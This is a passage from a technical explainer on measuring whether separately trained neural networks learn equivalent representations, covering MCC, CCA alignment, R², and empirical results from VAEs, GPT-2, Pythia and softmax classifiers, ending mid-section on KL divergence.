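The first step subtracts the smallest entry of each row from that row, and the second does the same for each column. The top-right and bottom-left entries are now zero, and they use each row and column once, so they form the best matching. In larger tables, these two steps often leave too few zeros for a complete matching. The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. It subtracts the smallest uncovered entry from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry where two lines cross, and looks for a matching again.

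Khemakhem and colleagues mention the auction algorithm as another method for the same problem. The choice of method affects the computing time but not the definition of the score.

### Aligned MCC

Run C has an MCC of only 0.866 with run A, although the two are affinely equivalent. To test affine equivalence, Khemakhem and colleagues align two runs linearly before computing the MCC. They find the alignment with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. CCA chooses one linear combination of each run's latents so that the two correlate as strongly as possible, then chooses further pairs the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations of these pairs are the canonical correlations, $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge \rho_n$.

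In practice, one calculation finds all the pairs together:

1. Whiten each run's latents.
2. Compute the matrix $K$ of correlations between the two whitened sets, keeping the signs.
3. Factor it as $K = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n)\,V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices. This is the singular value decomposition.
4. Multiply the first whitened set by $U^\top$ and the second by $V^\top$. The new coordinates are the pairs of combinations. Coordinate $j$ of one run has correlation $\rho_j$ with coordinate $j$ of the other, and zero correlation with the rest.

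On the inputs used for fitting, the aligned MCC is the average of the canonical correlations. On the other half, we apply the same whitening and matrices $U$ and $V$, then recompute the correlations. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* calls the aligned score "weak MCC" and the unaligned score "strong MCC", after the two forms of identifiability.

Whitening leaves runs A and C unchanged, because their latents are already uncorrelated with variance 1. The matrix $K$ is then

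$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & 0.50 \\ -0.50 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a rotation, so both canonical correlations are 1 and the aligned MCC is 1. The aligned MCC is also 1 for run B, because CCA can undo a reordering or a change of scale or sign.

For run D, whitening only divides $a_2^3$ by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{15}$. The matrix $K$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.775, which are the canonical correlations. The aligned MCC is 0.89, the same as without alignment. The two runs differ by the cubing of $a_2$, which no linear alignment can undo.

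#### How many dimensions to keep

Researchers often average only the first few canonical correlations. Willetts and Paige trained models with 50, 90 and 200 latents but kept 20 dimensions after CCA, as Khemakhem and colleagues had done with representations as large as the images themselves. One reason is that large representations may contain directions that are mostly noise. Whitening scales these up to the same variance as the informative ones, so including them lowers the average.

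But the remaining dimensions are the ones on which the two runs agree most. If we kept only one dimension for runs A and D, the aligned MCC would be 1 instead of 0.89, and the score would no longer reflect the difference in the second latent. Suppose two runs with 200 latents match perfectly in 20 directions and are unrelated in the other 180. The aligned MCC is 1 if we keep 20 dimensions and about 0.1 if we keep all 200.

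An aligned MCC supports affine equivalence of the whole representation only if it includes every dimension. With fewer dimensions, it measures how well the two runs agree on their best-matching part. This score is not directly comparable with an ordinary MCC over all 200 latents, because it may be higher if the alignment removed a rotation or if the average left out the latents that match worst.

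### R² and its direction

Another way to test affine equivalence is to predict one run's latents from the other's by linear regression. The score is the share of the variance that the prediction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \hat A f'(x) - \hat c\,\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \bar f\,\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat A$ and $\hat c$ are the fitted matrix and offset, and $\bar f$ is the average of $f(x)$. $R^2$ is 1 between runs A and C, since each is an exact linear function of the other, and it is also 1 between runs A and B. If we predict run A from run D, we recover $a_1$ exactly. For $a_2$, the share of variance explained is the squared correlation, $0.775^2 = 0.6$. Both latents of run A have variance 1, so $R^2 = (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$.

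Predicting run D from run A gives a different score. Run D's latents have variances 1 and 15, for a total of 16. Regression on run A explains all of the first variance and 60% of the second, or $1 + 9 = 10$, so the score is $10/16 = 0.625$. The relation between the runs is the same, but the score is lower because the badly predicted latent accounts for most of run D's variance. Computing $R^2$ for each latent separately and then averaging gives 0.8 in both directions.

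The asymmetry remains, however, when one run has lost information. Suppose a fifth run stores $a_1$ in both of its latents. We can predict this run perfectly from run A, so $R^2$ is 1. Predicting run A from the fifth run recovers $a_1$ but nothing about $a_2$, so $R^2$ is 0.5. The runs are not affinely equivalent, because the matrix that turns run A into the fifth run has no inverse. Computing $R^2$ in both directions reveals this, but an aligned MCC that kept one dimension would miss it, because CCA would find only one pair of directions, with a correlation of 1.

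If we whiten both runs first, $R^2$ no longer depends on the direction. It equals the average of the squared canonical correlations, which for runs A and D is again $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$. The aligned MCC averages the same correlations without squaring them, so it is at least as high when both scores use the same dimensions and the same inputs.

$R^2$ is also stricter than correlation on held-out inputs. If the fitted map predicts values exactly twice as large as the true ones (measured from the mean), the correlation is still 1 but $R^2$ is 0. $R^2$ is negative when the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean of the true values.

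Joshi and colleagues call MCC the more conservative measure because they believe it can never exceed $R^2$. Run D is a counterexample, with an MCC of 0.89 and an $R^2$ of 0.8. MCC can't exceed the average of the square roots of the latents' $R^2$ values, because the best combination of latents predicts at least as well as any single one. But a number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when squared, so $R^2$ can fall below MCC. An MCC of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean the same amount of agreement as an $R^2$ of 0.9.

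### Pearson or Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between two variables is to a straight line. Many of the theorems in the previous sections guarantee only coordinatewise equivalence. Run D meets that guarantee perfectly, yet its Pearson MCC is 0.89.

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks across all the inputs. Cubing preserves order, so $a_2$ and $a_2^3$ have the same ranks and a Spearman correlation of 1. The Spearman MCC of runs A and D is therefore 1. A continuous invertible function on an interval always rises or always falls, so any two runs related by such functions get a perfect score. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* uses Spearman correlation because it allows for relations that are not strictly linear.

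Using Spearman instead of Pearson correlation does not remove the effect of a rotation. For two Gaussian variables with Pearson correlation $r$, the Spearman correlation is $\tfrac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$, so Run C has a Spearman MCC of about 0.855, slightly below its Pearson MCC of 0.866.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation may matter little in practice. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues leaves an unknown function on each coordinate, so Spearman correlation fits it better, but they report Pearson scores for their simulations and found the Spearman results almost identical. If both scores are high and nearly equal, the functions relating matched latents are probably close to straight lines over most of the data. A Spearman score well above the Pearson score suggests strong curvature, as in run D, or a few extreme values.

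Some functions of a single latent lower both the Pearson and Spearman versions of MCC. To illustrate MCC, Khemakhem and colleagues describe the representation $(x_2^2, x_1^2)$ as perfectly correlated with two independent variables $(x_1, x_2)$ after matching. But for standard Gaussian variables, the Pearson correlation of $x$ with $x^2$ is zero because positive and negative values of $x$ cancel. The Spearman correlation is also zero, since $x^2$ first falls and then rises. If $x$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Pearson correlation would be 0.97.

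The two runs in this example score zero even though their latents are closely related. They are not equivalent in any of the three senses, because squaring loses the sign. Joshi and colleagues note that one can also compute MCC with measures that detect other kinds of nonlinear dependence. Such a measure could give $x$ and $x^2$ a high score, so a perfect score would no longer show that each run's latents can be recovered from the other's.

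### Which score tests which equivalence

The table compares run A with the other three runs. Aligned MCC keeps both dimensions, and $R^2$ is for predicting run A.

| Score | Equivalence it tests | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson MCC | Permutation | 1 | 0.866 | 0.89 |
| Spearman MCC | Coordinatewise | 1 | 0.855 | 1 |
| Aligned MCC | Affine | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| $R^2$ | Affine | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

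A single score below 1 doesn't identify the kind of difference. Runs C and D have almost the same Pearson MCC, but run C's score is below 1 because of a rotation and run D's because of a curve. The aligned MCC distinguishes them, since it rises to 1 for run C and stays at 0.89 for run D.

A perfect Pearson MCC proves permutation equivalence on the test distribution, because a correlation of 1 or $-1$ requires an exact straight-line relation. The formulas give no threshold above which an imperfect score means that two runs count as the same. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore compare their model with a version of the same network that lacks the conditioning variable and has no identifiability guarantee. Willetts and Paige compare three kinds of model across many combinations of dataset, architecture and number of latents, and test statistically whether one kind consistently scores higher than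 another.

### Where the test comes from

Researchers compared repeated runs of linear ICA before they did so with neural networks. Even when linear ICA is identifiable, its results can vary because its algorithms start from a random guess and work with limited data. In 2004, Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito described Icasso, which runs ICA many times, from different starting points or on resampled data, and groups the resulting components by their absolute correlations. A component that appears in nearly every run forms a tight cluster, while an unreliable one is scattered. Icasso can therefore assess each component separately, whereas MCC gives one number for a pair of runs.

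Joshi and colleagues trace the use of MCC in this field to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka on nonlinear ICA for time series. The method in that paper divides a series into segments and trains a network to recognise which segment each data point comes from. Hyvärinen and Morioka used MCC to compare the network's features with the true sources, which they knew because they had simulated the data. This comparison tests structural identifiability, with the true sources in place of a second run.

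In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem and colleagues compared representations from separate training runs instead of comparing a learned representation with the true factors. This let them test their theorems on photographs and handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown. They describe the experiment as the first of its kind in the recent identifiability literature, which had relied on simulated data. Comparisons with known factors are still common. Li and colleagues, for example, use MCC on simulated data when their theory guarantees recovery of individual latents. When it guarantees recovery only of the latent vector as a whole, they align the learned representation with the true one and report $R^2$.

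## How well do trained models agree across runs?

Separately trained models agree far more than they would by chance, but usually not closely enough to count as reordered copies of one another. In a comparison of several hundred VAEs trained on images, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) averaged about 0.6. Runs tend to match better after a linear alignment, and this match improves with more data, wider networks and longer training.

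### Energy-based models with and without labels

Khemakhem and colleagues ran an early test on real images in 2020, using the conditional energy-based model from *ICE-BeeM* with class labels as the conditioning variable. They trained it 20 times each on MNIST (greyscale images of handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), then did the same with an unconditional model that used the same network without labels. To make the test hard, they used a large modern network with as many features as the image has input numbers (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR), expecting that more features would leave more room for arbitrary differences between runs.

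Runs of the conditional model agreed with each other more closely than runs of the unconditional model did, both before and after linear alignment. Khemakhem and colleagues reported the agreement scores in plots, without numerical values, and took them as confirmation of their theorems.

However, the theorems do not cover these models. With 3,072 features, even the affine guarantee requires 3,073 suitable label values, and CIFAR-100 has only 100. If two runs give the same density for one label, they must agree on one weighted sum of the features, up to a constant, so 10 or 100 labels fix at most that many sums. Any further agreement must have come from the architecture or the training.

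The unconditional model was also a weak baseline, because its energy is the sum of its features and a perfect fit determines only that sum. For example, adding the brightness of the top-left pixel to feature 1 and subtracting it from feature 2 would leave the density unchanged. The comparison shows that labels help, but not how close either model came to permutation equivalence.

Khemakhem and colleagues also tested whether the more consistent features were more useful. They trained both models on eight of a dataset's ten classes, then used the features to tell the other two apart. With a small convolutional network and 50 features, the conditional model reached 77% accuracy on FashionMNIST (images of clothing), against 56% for the unconditional one. They attributed such gains to identifiability, but the gain disappeared with the large network from the agreement test. On CIFAR-10 both models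 reached about 80%, and on MNIST the unconditional model was slightly ahead, at 98.4% against 97.8%. Low agreement between runs need not mean low accuracy, because two runs can learn different features that are equally good for a task.

### Three kinds of VAE

Willetts and Paige published their scores as numbers, for three kinds of model:

- the iVAE, which receives each image's class label;
- VaDE, a VAE whose prior is a Gaussian mixture learned during training, so that it sorts the images into clusters of its own without seeing any labels;
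- the plain VAE, which has a standard Gaussian prior and neither labels nor clusters.

Willetts and Paige trained all three kinds of model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 50, 90 or 200 latents and ten seeds for each setting. VaDE had 40 clusters for MNIST and 100 for the other datasets. The encoders and decoders were fully connected, convolutional or residual networks, but the published scores include no residual networks on MNIST, which leaves 24 combinations of architecture, dataset and latent size. Willetts and Paige report 480 models in total, but 24 combinations with three kinds of model and ten seeds make 720, and 480 would cover only two of the three kinds.

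They did not tune the architectures. They wanted to know how robust the agreement was across reasonable choices, not whether some lucky design could produce it. Averaging their scores over architectures and datasets gives the following MCCs:

| Latents | iVAE | VaDE | Plain VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 90 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| All settings | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

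The number of latents made much more difference than the kind of model. The true averages may be even lower, because the 55 pairs Willetts and Paige report may include each of the ten runs compared with itself. Without those ten self-comparisons, the overall averages would be about 0.53 for the iVAE and VaDE and 0.50 for the plain VAE, and the order of the models would stay the same.

Willetts and Paige compared pairs of model types using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference in MCC for each of the 24 combinations, ranks the differences by size, and compares the sum of the ranks for the positive differences with the sum for the negative ones. They found no significant difference between the iVAE and VaDE ($p = 0.422$). The plain VAE differed significantly from the iVAE ($p = 0.029$) and from VaDE ($p = 0.039$), though Willetts and Paige doubt that the difference matters in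 practice.

Even the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. A common correction for running three tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which neither result meets. The 24 combinations are also not independent, because they reuse the same three datasets.

The iVAE's average lead over the plain VAE comes entirely from one architecture on one dataset. With convolutional networks on MNIST, the iVAE scored 0.68, 0.71 and 0.84 as the number of latents grew, while the plain VAE scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.60. Across the other 21 settings, both models average 0.597. The iVAE was ahead in 17 of those, never by more than about 0.03, and behind in four, once by 0.14.

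Willetts and Paige also aligned the runs linearly and scored the 20 best-matching dimensions. VaDE then scored consistently higher than the iVAE when the networks were fully connected, and about the same with the other two architectures.

### How much agreement is 0.6?

The latents of a perfectly fitted plain VAE can be rotated in any way without changing the fit. If each run settled on a random rotation and the runs were otherwise identical, the MCC would be roughly 0.3 for 50 latents and 0.2 for 200. The plain VAEs scored 0.69 and 0.50, so something in the training must favour particular axes. One candidate is the lower bound that VAEs maximise, which can favour some rotations over others.

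But a correlation of 0.6 between matched latents falls far short of permutation equivalence. A linear prediction of one latent from the other would explain only 36% of its variance. If latent 12 tracks the slant of a digit in one run, the best-matching latent in another run may track slant only loosely.

Willetts and Paige conclude that models with latent clusters are "empirically identifiable to the same degree" as models with labels. The scores support the claim that the degree is the same. Willetts and Paige also mention MCC values often above 0.9, but the highest average over all latents in any setting is 0.84. The values above 0.9 can therefore only describe the best-matched latents, or runs that were aligned first.

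### Why did models without labels do as well?

The iVAE had no guarantee in this experiment either. With Gaussian latents, the iVAE theorem requires 101 labels for 50 latents and 401 for 200, but all three datasets have only ten classes. Willetts and Paige point this out and conclude that having enough labels is sufficient but not necessary for identifiability. But with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, it is just as fair to say that the iVAE lacked the guarantee and did not achieve the identifiability the theorem would have guaranteed.

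Willetts and Paige suggest that VaDE learns clusters that take the place of the missing labels. An architecture with particular biases, trained repeatedly on the same data, should find much the same clusters each time. Willetts and Paige do not dispute the impossibility results, which concern models flexible enough to represent any function.

One of their side experiments counts against this explanation. They replaced VaDE's learned clusters with arbitrary ones on CIFAR-10, using 50 latents and fully connected networks. For each image they computed seven sums of the pixel values, with a random sign on every pixel in each sum, and used the signs of the seven sums to assign the image to one of 128 groups. Each run drew its own random signs, so the groups differed between runs. Agreement was lower than with VaDE, but Willetts and Paige still call it respectable. Since the runs did not share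 groups, shared clusters can't have been the main source of agreement. The results for the plain VAE, which has no clusters, also support this conclusion.

The theorem of Kivva and colleagues for Gaussian mixture priors offers another explanation, since it requires no labels. Whether VaDE qualifies depends on the decoder, which must be injective and piecewise affine:

- The fully connected decoders use leaky ReLU, and their layers never get narrower on the way from the latents to the pixels. Such networks generically meet the condition.
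- The convolutional decoders use an activation function that is curved for negative inputs, so they are not piecewise affine. They also begin by reducing the latents to 64 numbers, so with 90 or 200 latents they cannot be injective.

MNIST is also excluded, because Willetts and Paige modelled its pixels as black or white and the theorem does not cover discrete data. The clearest remaining candidates are the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For these, the theorem implies that perfectly trained VaDE runs are permutation equivalent, provided that the clusters' variances differ suitably. VaDE should therefore score close to 1, while plain VAE runs could score far lower because they could still differ by any rotation. But in these six settings VaDE averaged 0.62 and the plain VAE 0.59. The theorem shows that labels are unnecessary in principle, but it explains very little of this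 pattern.

It fits the simulated data in the same paper much better. Willetts and Paige generated five latents in 20 segments, each with its own Gaussian means and variances, and mixed them with a four-layer leaky ReLU network. The 20 segments exceed the 11 that the iVAE requires. The data also come from a Gaussian mixture passed through a piecewise affine function, as Kivva and colleagues assume. Willetts and Paige compared the learned latents with the true ones, using ten seeds and between 100 and 2,000 samples per segment. VaDE recovered the true latents at least as well as the iVAE, without using segment labels. VaDE runs that fitted the data better also tended to recover the latents better, as one would expect if the remaining error came from imperfect training rather than from a real ambiguity.

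### More data, wider networks and longer training

The theorems assume a perfect fit, which real training never reaches, so it matters whether models agree more as their fit improves. Roeder and colleagues tested this for the softmax models their theorem covers.

The first experiment was a simulation that met every assumption. Its data points came from a two-dimensional Gaussian and were divided into 18 classes by direction. A network was trained on these classes, and its predictions became the new labels, so that a second network of the same design could in principle reproduce them exactly. The representation had two coordinates, for which three suitable classes would have been enough. After about 4,000 training steps, the average canonical correlation between two runs had risen to its maximum. Plotting the first aligned coordinates from the two runs against each other gave nearly a straight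 line.

A harder experiment used CIFAR-10 without its class labels. The model saw a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among patches from other photographs. Its representation had 64 coordinates. Roeder and colleagues varied one thing at a time:

- Agreement rose as training went on.
- Agreement was higher when they trained on more images.
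- Agreement was higher in wider networks, over a range from 64 to 8,192 hidden units per layer.

They used five pairs of models per setting to measure the effects of dataset size and width, and they too published the scores as plots. All the trends are in the direction the theorem would suggest, but they don't establish that agreement would eventually reach 1, since a curve can rise steadily and still level off below that.

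The effect of width is compatible with the VAE results, where larger models agreed less, because the two studies enlarged different parts of the model. Willetts and Paige increased the number of latents, which adds coordinates that have to match. Roeder and colleagues kept the representation at 64 coordinates and widened the layers that compute it, and the extra hidden units help a network fit its task.

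### Language models of different sizes

Roeder and colleagues also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2. They fed about 2,000 sentences to each model and recorded the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, along with three earlier layers. For every pair of models, they used PCA to drop directions with little variance and then applied CCA, repeating this with 16, 64, 256 and 768 principal components. The last layers agreed much more closely than the earlier ones.

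This is the pattern one would hope for, because the softmax theorem is only about the last layer. Strictly, the theorem does not cover this comparison, because it concerns two representations with the same number of coordinates. The four GPT-2 models have different numbers, starting at 768 for the smallest.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction and the diversity condition. For example, the earlier classifier of cats, dogs and horses had two coordinates and the label vectors $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose that another run has three coordinates and the label vectors $(0,0,5)$, $(1,0,5)$ and $(0,1,5)$. The third coordinate adds the same amount, $5f_3(x)$, to every label's score, so it doesn't affect the predictions. It could be any function of the photograph, however nonlinear. If the two runs make the same predictions, their first two coordinates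 must be identical, but the full representations are not linearly equivalent.

In general, the predictions depend only on the part of $f(x)$ that contributes to its inner products with the differences between token vectors. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps this part and discards the rest, and let $P'$ do the same for the other model. Marconato and colleagues prove that if two models give the same probabilities, then

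$$P f(x) = A\,P' f'(x)$$

for every text $x$, where $A$ is invertible as a map between the two retained subspaces. A matching relation holds for the token vectors. The converse holds too. If the two sets of relations fit together so that the inner products are unchanged, the models give the same probabilities.

The two subspaces must have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It depends only on the probabilities, not on how a model computes them. If a larger GPT-2 had an effective complexity above 768, no amount of training would make the smallest GPT-2 match its predictions exactly.

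The theorem allows two models from different runs to make identical predictions and still get a low $R^2$ over all their coordinates, if much of the variance lies in directions that don't affect the predictions. A test of the theorem would project the representations onto the directions that affect the predictions before aligning them. PCA can't replace this projection, because it keeps the directions with the most variance, and these need not be the ones that affect the predictions.

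Marconato and colleagues use the result to explain why many language models share certain geometric regularities. A well-known one is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". As in the softmax proof, each difference determines a log-ratio of probabilities for any text $s$. If the two differences are parallel, then

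$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

with the same non-zero $\beta$ for every text. This equation mentions only probabilities, so if it holds for one model, it holds for every model with the same predictions. Within the subspace that affects the predictions, the differences are therefore parallel in all such models or in none. Outside it, they may point in any direction.

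A similar result covers some linear probes. Suppose a linear function can recover a model's answer to "Is the text written in English?" from its representation of the text alone. Under conditions that keep everything relevant inside the retained subspaces, such a function also exists for every model with the same predictions.

Real language models only approximate these assumptions. Two models trained on the same text do not give exactly the same probabilities, and a fixed number of coordinates may be too few to represent the true distribution. Marconato and colleagues add that a softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability, while many sequences never occur in real text. Their proof also requires both models to use the same set of tokens.

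### Autoencoders and pretrained models

The most recent scores come from Nelson and colleagues. They studied layers followed by further nonlinear layers, such as the latents of an autoencoder. Their theory relates the disagreement between runs to how much the decoder stretches or shrinks distances. To test it, they trained pairs of autoencoders on MNIST, each with two latents. The weight matrices were orthogonal, so the distortion came mainly from the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is an ordinary ReLU, and at $\alpha = 1$ the whole network is linear.

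They trained ten pairs for each of six values of $\alpha$ and excluded 11 of the 60 for poor reconstruction. For each remaining pair, they fitted the best rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection and shift) and measured the average distance remaining between the two codes for an image. This distance shrank towards zero as the decoder's distortion did. That is unsurprising in the linear case, since a linear autoencoder does much the same as PCA, but the more informative intermediate values of $\alpha$ followed the same trend. So did a second experiment with a separate pair of autoencoders for each digit. The runs agreed even though they did not reconstruct the images perfectly, so models can be consistent without performing their task perfectly.

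Nelson and colleagues then compared four pairs of larger models. One pair is two runs of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and another is two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The other two pairs are masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image. In one of these pairs, the two models differ in size. The table gives the average distance between matched representations after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations. A value of 0 is a perfect match.

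| Pair | Permutation | ICA, then permutation | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

In every pair, the linear alignment left a much smaller error than the permutation did, and for the masked autoencoders the error was less than a quarter as large. These runs encode nearly the same information in differently mixed coordinates, as expected if affine equivalence nearly holds and permutation equivalence does not.

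Other results in the table fit the theory less well. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but its error is about three times that of the masked autoencoders. For language models, the softmax theorem allows any linear map, so a rigid alignment could have been much worse than a linear one, but its error was only slightly higher (0.150 against 0.131). For masked autoencoders, the theory predicts that a rigid alignment will nearly suffice, but allowing any linear map cut the error by more than half in both pairs.

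Some of that reduction may be overfitting, because Nelson and colleagues fitted and scored the alignments on the same data, and a general linear map has about twice as many free parameters as a rotation. A few unusual inputs can also make the largest distance very big, which makes every error look small, so the errors can't be converted into an MCC or an $R^2$.

### Applying ICA after training

The ICA column of the table shows whether linear ICA can remove the mixing without fitting one run to the other. Nelson and colleagues applied linear ICA to each model's representation separately, then matched the coordinates. If two representations differ by a linear map and meet the conditions of linear ICA, ICA should find the same components in both.

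Nelson and colleagues found that ICA closed 25% of the gap between the permutation error and the rigid error for Pythia, 40% for ResNet-18, and 59% and 38% for the two pairs of masked autoencoders. Closing the whole gap would have been surprising, because the best rigid alignment requires both models' representations of the same inputs, whereas ICA uses only one model at a time. After ICA, the permutation error was still at least 1.3 times the rigid error in every pair.

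ICA also brought the coordinates closer to known factors. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, three computer-generated and one photographed with a robot arm. They scored modularity, the degree to which each latent encodes only one factor. Applying ICA to the latents raised the average from 0.39 to 0.65. Among the specialised models they compared, the β-VAE had the highest average, 0.59. It is a VAE that puts extra weight on keeping the encoder's output close to the prior. These are best-case scores because they used the known factors to choose among training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

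On real data, they applied the same step to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to distinguish cells with a disrupted gene from untreated cells in batches it had not seen. It used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time and so depend on the choice of axes. The score was the probability of ranking a random disrupted sample above a random untreated one, where guessing gives 0.5. For the gene EIF3H, the score was 0.682 with the original representation, 0.724 after whitening, and 0.749 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.725, so the improvement over whitening alone came from the axes ICA found. ICA gave the highest score for all six genes tested, but its lead over whitening was only 0.004 to 0.025.

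## If two models fit almost equally well, are their representations almost the same?

Two classifiers can give nearly the same probabilities for every input and still have representations that no affine map even approximately relates. The exact theorems don't rule this out, because they only cover models whose distributions are equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this can happen with softmax models. They also give a different measure of closeness under which similar distributions do imply similar representations.

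### What KL divergence leaves out

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give the labels of an input $x$ the probabilities $p$ and $p'$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

Nielsen and colleagues average this over the inputs. Standard classifier training minimises the same average, with the data's label distribution in place of $p$.

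KL divergence weights the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each label by the first model's probability for that label. A label with a probability of one in a million therefore adds almost nothing, even if the second model makes it a thousand times less likely. But the proof of the exact softmax theorem recovers the representation from unweighted log-ratios between the probabilities of different labels. Two models can be very close in KL divergence and still differ in these log-ratios.

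### Moving the clusters

Suppose a classifier with two coordinates sorts photographs into four classes, and two runs learn these label vectors, all of length $\rho$:

| Label | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | $(\rho, 0)$ | $(\rho, 0)$ |
| Dog | $(0, \rho)$ | $(0, \rho)$ |
| Horse | $(-\rho, 0)$ | $(0, -\rho)$ |
| Bird | $(0, -\rho)$ | $(-\rho, 0)$ |

The second run swaps the vectors for horse and bird. Suppose every photograph's representation has length 1 and lies less than 45 degrees from its label's vector. The second run leaves the representations of cats and dogs unchanged, but rotates those of horses 90 degrees anticlockwise and those of birds 90 degrees clockwise. Each photograph's representation therefore makes the same angle with its label's vector in both runs.

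In the first run, a horse photograph lies 10 degrees from the horse vector, on the side nearer to dog. In the second run, it lies 10 degrees from the new horse vector, on the side nearer to bird. With $\rho = 3$, both runs give horse a probability of 0.89, but the first gives dog 0.078 and the second gives it 0.002. The KL divergence for this photograph is 0.24. With $\rho = 12$, both runs give horse more than 0.9999, and the divergence falls to 0.0008. The probability of dog is now about a million times higher in the first run than in the second, but it is so small in both that the difference hardly affects the divergence.

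No affine map relates the two runs. The cats and dogs have the same vectors in both, and only the identity map fixes them all, but the horses and birds have different vectors in each run. If the four classes are equally common and tightly clustered, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so the aligned MCC, which is their mean, is 0.5. Lengthening the label vectors doesn't change this score, because the photographs' vectors stay fixed.

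Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any representation with at least two coordinates and any number of labels greater than the number of coordinates. The exact theorem also requires more labels than coordinates, and adding labels beyond that minimum does not rule out these pairs. They also show that sometimes no continuous map, even a curved one, relates the two runs. In the first run, dogs and horses near the border between their clusters have almost the same vector, at about 135 degrees. In the second run, the dogs are still there but the horses are at about 225 degrees. If the inputs vary continuously across such a border, one of the networks must be discontinuous, unless it gives different inputs the same vector.

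The next table gives their values for pairs of models built this way, as the label vectors grow longer. The last column is the mean canonical correlation, which is the aligned MCC with all dimensions kept.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
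| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

### Equal losses

The same construction works for the training loss. If every input has exactly one correct label and lies closest in angle to that label's vector, lengthening the label vectors drives the loss of both runs towards zero. Two runs can therefore have identical losses, as close to zero as we like, and still fail the affine test. Training also tends to lengthen the label vectors, because longer vectors lower the loss once every input is classified correctly.

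Text often violates the assumption of one correct label, because several next tokens can be plausible. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that the rest of the vocabulary still has negligible probability, so the probabilities two models assign to those remaining tokens can differ by large factors with little effect on how well either model fits.

They looked for the effect in real classifiers by training a ResNet-18 with a two-coordinate representation on CIFAR-10. Each class formed a cluster, and some pairs, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run. But in one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

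This is good evidence that models with equal losses can have different representations. But the two runs' predictions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.13, higher than in any row of the table above. Neither fit was close to perfect, since a loss of 1.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.3 for the correct class.

Using only two coordinates may also exaggerate the problem. Ten clusters can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, even if we ignore rotations and reflections. With nine coordinates, ten label vectors can all be equally far apart, and any rearrangement of them is then a rotation or reflection, which an affine alignment would undo.

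### A distance that does bound dissimilarity

The softmax proof can be made approximate by keeping track of the error. As before, let the columns of $L$ and $L'$ be the difference vectors of the two runs, and let $e(x)$ be the difference between their log-ratios for input $x$. Then

$$f(x) = A f'(x) + (L^\top)^{-1} e(x)$$

Two models' representations are nearly linearly related if their log-ratios nearly match for both likely and unlikely labels, unless the inverse matrix has very large entries.

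Nielsen and colleagues build a distance between distributions from a standardised version of this error. They choose a reference label $y_0$ and let $\psi_y$ be the standard deviation, across inputs, of $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$. For each other label in the comparison, they compute

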